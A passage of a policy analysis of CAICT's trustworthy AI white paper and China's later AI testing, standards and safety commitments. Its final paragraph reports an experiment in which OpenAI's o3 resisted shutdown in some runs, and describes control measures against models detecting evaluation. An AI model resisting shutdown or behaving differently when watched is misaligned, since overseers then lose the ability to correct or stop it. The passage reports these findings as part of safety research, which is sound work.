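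CSET's phrase "diversity and tolerance" matters more, because it makes this characteristic look further from the EU's "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness" than it is. The Chinese is 多元包容, and the second half can mean either tolerance or inclusiveness, so CSET's translation is legitimate. Sheehan chose "diversity and inclusiveness" and Wang "Diversity and Inclusion". Tolerance suggests putting up with people who are different, whereas the white paper's subject here is fair treatment by algorithms.

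The more serious problems are in CSET's summary, which many readers will see before the text or instead of it. The summary says the white paper recommends federated learning and differential privacy to help AI systems "withstand cyberattacks". The white paper itself presents them as ways to protect personal data, and covers defences against attacks under "stability". A 2023 vocabulary study by CSET researchers also lists federated learning among privacy techniques. The mistake makes one of the white paper's clearest overlaps with Western privacy work look like a concern about security.

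The summary's phrase "cautious approach" to AGI research could mislead readers into thinking the white paper is closer than it is to the views of those Western researchers who want to hold AGI back. The white paper recommends planning for risks early, which is cautious in a sense, but CAICT and JD Explore Academy want China to explore routes to AGI at the same time.

*Anquan* (安全) is hard to translate because it covers both safety and security. NIST calls a system safe if it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment, and secure if it is protected against unauthorised access and use. CSET chose "security" in the preface, which is clearly right in "national security" but debatable where Xi asks for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable. Using "safe" there would make the preface sound closer to NIST and less like a national security document. Siddiqui and colleagues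 describe a use of *anquan* that fits neither English word well. In its tests of large models, CAICT put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography, while the Biden administration treated chemical risks from AI as a weapons issue.

The choice between "safety" and "security" as a translation of *anquan* does not affect the table above, because none of the five characteristics has the word in its name, but it often affects claims about how much Chinese institutions care about "AI safety." When Jeffrey Ding translated CAICT's 2025 report for ChinAI, he used both words in the title, as "Safety/Security."

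## The two white papers of 2022 and CAICT's later work on AI testing

In April 2022, nine months after the trustworthy AI paper, CAICT published a survey of the whole field, the *Artificial Intelligence White Paper (2022)*. In the preface, CAICT predicts that AI will develop along three "dimensions": technological innovation, engineering practice, and "trustworthiness and safety". CSET translated *anquan* as "safety" here but as "security" in the 2021 preface, so English readers could see a change of emphasis that came partly from the translation.

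### The 2022 survey and its grading scheme

Innovation covers algorithms, chips and data. According to the Chinese original, CAICT's *人工智能白皮书（2022年）* (2022), pre-trained models and their training data were growing 300-fold a year. That rate can't have lasted long. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and two more years of such growth would have produced a model with nearly 16 quadrillion. But CAICT correctly predicted, seven months before ChatGPT's release, that developers would keep enlarging their models and would train them on text, images and speech together.

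Engineering means turning a model that works in a laboratory into a product that many customers can use. CAICT thought companies would soon stop building each AI system as a one-off project, because they now had standard tools for preparing data, training models and monitoring them in use. Medicine was among the fields furthest along. By the end of August 2021, 28 AI products had obtained the Chinese certificate for the riskiest class of medical device.

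On trustworthiness, CAICT mostly reuses its 2021 work. It prints a diagram of the trustworthy AI framework, cites the earlier paper, and lists the same supporting technologies. It adds that attacks had moved from digital files into the physical world, where a pattern stuck on a stop sign can make a self-driving car read it as a speed limit sign, and that developers must secure the whole system, including the operating system, outside software libraries and hardware. Because CAICT is citing itself, this reuse is not evidence that the 2021 paper had wider influence.

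The survey also contains a separate security framework with four parts. A company sets its security goals, works out what capabilities it needs to meet them, and supports those capabilities with technology and management. For the bank that lets customers log in by face, the goal might be that nobody can log in as someone else. The bank would then need to detect false faces, which takes both detection software and a manager responsible for retesting it. CAICT wanted such a framework above all for systems that affect national security, the economy and social stability. The diagram's footnote links to a CAICT page from December 2020, so CAICT did not derive the framework from the 2021 trustworthy AI paper.

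CAICT's most original proposal is a way to grade AI systems by autonomy and risk. It sorts them into three types: systems that assist people, systems that share the work with people, and fully autonomous systems. It then divides each type into three risk levels (low to medium, high, and very high) based on the system's importance and the harm it could do. Software that points out possible tumours to a doctor, for example, has little autonomy but might still be high risk.

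CAICT offered the scheme to fix a weakness in existing rules. It complained that the EU's draft AI Act, Canada's directive on automated decisions and China's own guidance on algorithms either required grading without explaining how to do it or listed examples that new kinds of AI would soon make outdated. The criticism is reasonable, but CAICT's alternative takes up one paragraph and doesn't say how to measure harm or where one level ends and the next begins.

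A more detailed scheme with the same two axes later appeared in Chinese finance. According to CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, it has four levels of autonomy and a risk grade that depends on whether customers' money, the institution's own money or the wider market is at stake. CAICT's AI institute co-wrote the study that sets out the scheme, so the two axes may well come from the 2022 survey, but the 2026 report does not credit it.

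### Software frameworks as operating systems

The frameworks in CAICT's *White Paper on AI Framework Development (2022)*, published in February of that year, are programming toolkits, not systems of governance. They spare engineers from working out the mathematics of training by hand. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, w, and predicts y by multiplying w by x. In one training example x is 2 and the right answer is 10. If w starts at 3, the model predicts 6, and the squared error is 16. The framework records the calculation as a chain of simple steps (multiply, subtract, square), looks up the derivative of each, and combines them:

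d(error)/dw = 2 × (wx − y) × x = 2 × (6 − 10) × 2 = −16.

The minus sign means that a larger w would reduce the error. With a step size of 0.05, the framework raises w from 3 to 3.8, and the squared error falls to 5.76. Programmers call the framework's calculation of the derivative automatic differentiation. A large model has billions of numbers to adjust at once, so the framework also has to divide the work among many chips. Huawei's framework, MindSpore, did this across 4,096 chips for PengCheng PanGu, a Chinese language model with 200 billion parameters.

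CAICT compares a framework to an operating system because both sit between the chip and the application, so developers do not have to write separate code for every make of chip. The comparison is also about market power. Windows became established together with Intel's processors, and Android and iOS with ARM's chip designs. CAICT expects the pairing of AI framework and AI chip to determine the industry's main technical route in a similar way, at least "to a certain extent". This was an uncomfortable prospect for China because Google and Meta controlled the two leading frameworks, though CAICT does not put it that bluntly.

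Unlike Windows, TensorFlow and PyTorch are open source, so Chinese companies can copy them and adapt them to Chinese chips without asking Google or Meta. But switching frameworks still takes a lot of work. CAICT notes that a model trained in one framework will not usually run in another, and that chip makers have to adapt their products to each framework.

The paper's figures for January 2022 come from GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers share code.

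| Framework | Main developer | GitHub stars | GitHub contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | Google | 163,000 | 3,056 |
| PyTorch | Meta | 53,700 | 2,137 |
| PaddlePaddle | Baidu | 17,500 | 524 |
| MindSpore | Huawei | 2,700 | 267 |

CAICT treats GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, as a reflection of market share. This is doubtful, since people rarely remove a star when they stop using something. The ranking was reversed among 2021 research papers that used a framework, with 58.56% using PyTorch and 12.38% using TensorFlow. CAICT concluded that TensorFlow led in industry and PyTorch in universities. PyTorch has since become the usual choice for large models in industry too, while PaddlePaddle and MindSpore are still used mainly in China.

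MindSpore looked stronger on Gitee, a Chinese counterpart of GitHub, where it ranked first with 6,100 stars. It also appeared in 10% of framework-based papers in October 2021, which CAICT calls remarkable. Funding may explain some of those papers. Just before giving that figure, CAICT mentions that a fund set up by Huawei and a Chinese AI association had spent 16 million yuan on more than 120 projects.

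CAICT recommends common interfaces between frameworks and chips, so that a chip maker could adapt its product once instead of once per framework. It wants Chinese companies and universities to build open-source communities at home and participate more in international ones. It also calls for supporting government bodies and companies that buy AI infrastructure services, and suggests that city computing centres use "high-quality AI frameworks such as MindSpore". The first two recommendations would make it easier to change frameworks, while the last would give Chinese frameworks, particularly Huawei's MindSpore, some protection from competition as they start out.

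A short passage on trustworthiness describes tools that apply parts of the 2021 framework. Captum helps developers explain the decisions of PyTorch models, and MindSpore XAI and Baidu's InterpretDL do the same for the Chinese deep learning frameworks. MindSpore Armor and PaddleSleeve test how well a model withstands manipulated inputs. When a deep learning framework includes such tools, developers don't have to build the tests themselves.

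### New rules since 2021

In 2021, CAICT and JD Explore Academy called for more legislation on trustworthy AI. A great deal followed, though the timing does little to show that their call led to it. The Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021, but legislators had published a first draft in 2020. In its April 2022 survey, CAICT noted that China still had no general AI law, and in January 2026 it was still describing separate rules for particular technologies, such as recommendation algorithms and generative AI.

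The most important of these are the interim measures on generative AI, which CAC published in July 2023. Companies that offer chatbots or image generators to the public must register them, and 302 systems had been registered by the end of 2024, according to Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China*. The authorities test for discrimination, among other things, which fits the white paper's fairness requirement. But the measures also require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion. Yaqiu Wang, writing in *China Brief* (2026), argues that this makes information control a core design requirement for Chinese models. None of the white paper's five characteristics covers political content, so that requirement must have come from elsewhere.

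CAICT often explains rules that already exist. In his March 2023 slides, Wang Yuntao advises companies to put a visible label on synthetic video for viewers and a hidden watermark in it for regulators. Chinese rules on synthetic media had required companies to mark such material since January 2023.

CAICT listed two further rules that were still in draft at the start of 2026, one from MIIT and other departments on ethics services for AI and one from CAC on chatbots that act as companions.

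CAICT has a more direct role in technical standards. It is leading work on an industry standard for how companies manage AI risks, a subject close to the white paper's chapter on company practice. A national standard for testing large models, the Standardization Administration of China's *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), has been in force since 28 February 2025. It groups its indicators by what a model can do, under understanding and generation, rather than by the five characteristics.

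### From product ratings to safety tests

The steady growth of CAICT's evaluation programme has confirmed the prediction about testing that Matt Sheehan made in MacroPolo. The programme is older than the white paper, and CAICT had been testing AI products for other organisations since 2018.

*Chinese AISI Counterparts* (2024), a study of Chinese bodies that do similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes, found that CAICT's early tests of "trustworthy" AI had little to do with safety. Two of the three test categories in 2021 mainly measured usefulness, such as the quality of machine translation. The third dealt with risk, but largely with content control. CAICT's laboratory tested 107 products and services from more than 60 companies that year.

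Companies have a commercial reason to take part, because they can show a good score to customers. SenseTime's *A First in China*, for instance, announces that the company's model received the highest possible rating, Level 4+, in a CAICT evaluation of models that handle several kinds of data. CAICT launched that evaluation in January 2025 under the "Trusted AI" name. Because the programme depends on willing companies, CAICT has some incentive to please them, though this does not show that its ratings are too generous.

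In 2023, CAICT published a sequel to its 2021 white paper with Tsinghua University and Ant Group, a financial technology company. According to BestHub's online outline, *2023 Trusted AI White Paper*, the sequel covers the new demands that large models create and proposes a system and tools for evaluating trustworthiness. It addresses one of the main gaps in the 2021 paper, the lack of agreed measurements.

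CAICT's general test platform for large models is called Fangsheng, after the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history. By March 2024, CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu and the start-up Zhipu. CAICT was still publishing Fangsheng results in February 2026.

Fangsheng includes the AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT developed with AIIA. In 2024 it had 400,000 questions in Chinese, under three headings:

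- "Bottom lines and red lines" covers illegal and politically sensitive content.
- Data security covers personal privacy and company secrets.
- Social ethics ranges from discrimination and insults to mental health, and includes a category called "AI consciousness", with tests for "appeals for rights" and "anti-human inclinations".

Data security and discrimination have clear counterparts in the 2021 framework. Political content reflects Chinese regulatory requirements. Explainability, one of the white paper's main concerns, is not among the headings. The purpose of the consciousness tests is uncertain. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* suggests that CAICT may want to know whether a model has such inclinations, or may only worry that its answers could make users think it does.

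CAICT started with a framework that had no tests, but by January 2026 its benchmark had grown to more than a million test items and over 20 methods of attack. A new version had added a section on frontier risks, which are those from the most advanced models. CAICT reported that language models gave false or unfounded output in more than 10% of its tests, and that models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30%. China still has no common standard for what counts as a pass, and CAICT acknowledged that the industry had not agreed on test methods, datasets or measurements, which made results from different institutions hard to compare.

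### Company commitments and the safety network

In December 2024, AIIA published its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments*, which CAICT had drafted. Signatories promise to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be open about risks, and do safety research. Seventeen companies signed at first, including Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek, and 22 had signed by January 2026.

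The commitments overlap with the white paper's advice to companies, but they more closely resemble two earlier sets of promises. AIIA issued the first, a pledge of self-discipline, in 2019. AI developers from several countries made the second at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) point out in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that the new text closely follows it. Only one Chinese company, Zhipu, signed the Seoul promises at the summit, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The AIIA version brought similar promises to many more Chinese companies.

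It is harder to tell how well the companies have kept their promises. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed 43 practices, including how they organise their safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and respond to emergencies. These are the companies' own accounts, and CAICT suggests that outside testing could in future check whether they are true. As of October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues found that compliance with the Seoul promises was patchy worldwide and said that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled them.

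That same July, CAICT led the release of a successor, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at a conference in Shanghai. According to CAICT's announcement, it adds a promise of international cooperation and a duty to guard against the misuse of AI in high-risk situations. Elmgren and colleagues noted that DeepSeek was absent from the new framework. In a comment on their article, a reader objected that the framework was a plan for later work, that no company had yet been asked to sign it, and that DeepSeek had just reported on the first set of commitments. CAICT's announcement lists no signatories, so DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence of its attitude to safety.

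The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 alongside the Paris AI summit, was the body behind the new framework. It is China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, but is a network of existing institutions rather than a new agency. CAICT is a member, and Wei Kai of CAICT is one of the network's leaders. As of October 2025, CnAISDA had no staff or budget of its own and worked mainly on relations with other countries, so testing remained with members such as CAICT and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. CAICT's testing work and its role in AIIA explain its place in the network better than anything it wrote in 2021.

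### Insurance, shared responsibility and AGI

The recommendation on insurance seems to have had the least effect on CAICT's own work. In its January 2026 report, CAICT mentions insurance only as an industry that uses AI, not as a way to compensate people harmed by AI.

The report does develop the 2021 paper's advice to companies. It gives separate duties to those who develop, install and use a model, whereas the 2021 paper treated one company as responsible throughout. CAICT now acknowledges the problem that the JD researchers raised in 2022 about adapting another organisation's model. A company that does this can add filters afterwards, but these do not remove faults inside the model.

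CAICT's work on AGI has moved from a general call for early research to specific dangers. In a November 2023 report on large models, CAICT listed loss of human control among the risks. By January 2026 it was citing experiments, including one in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being switched off in 7 of 100 runs. The "one-button shutdown" recommended in 2021 is of limited use if the system can disable it. CAICT now proposes tests that prevent a model from detecting whether it is being evaluated, and monitoring of the reasoning it writes before it answers. For these methods CAICT cites work by Anthropic, OpenAI and other Western groups, not the 2021 white paper.
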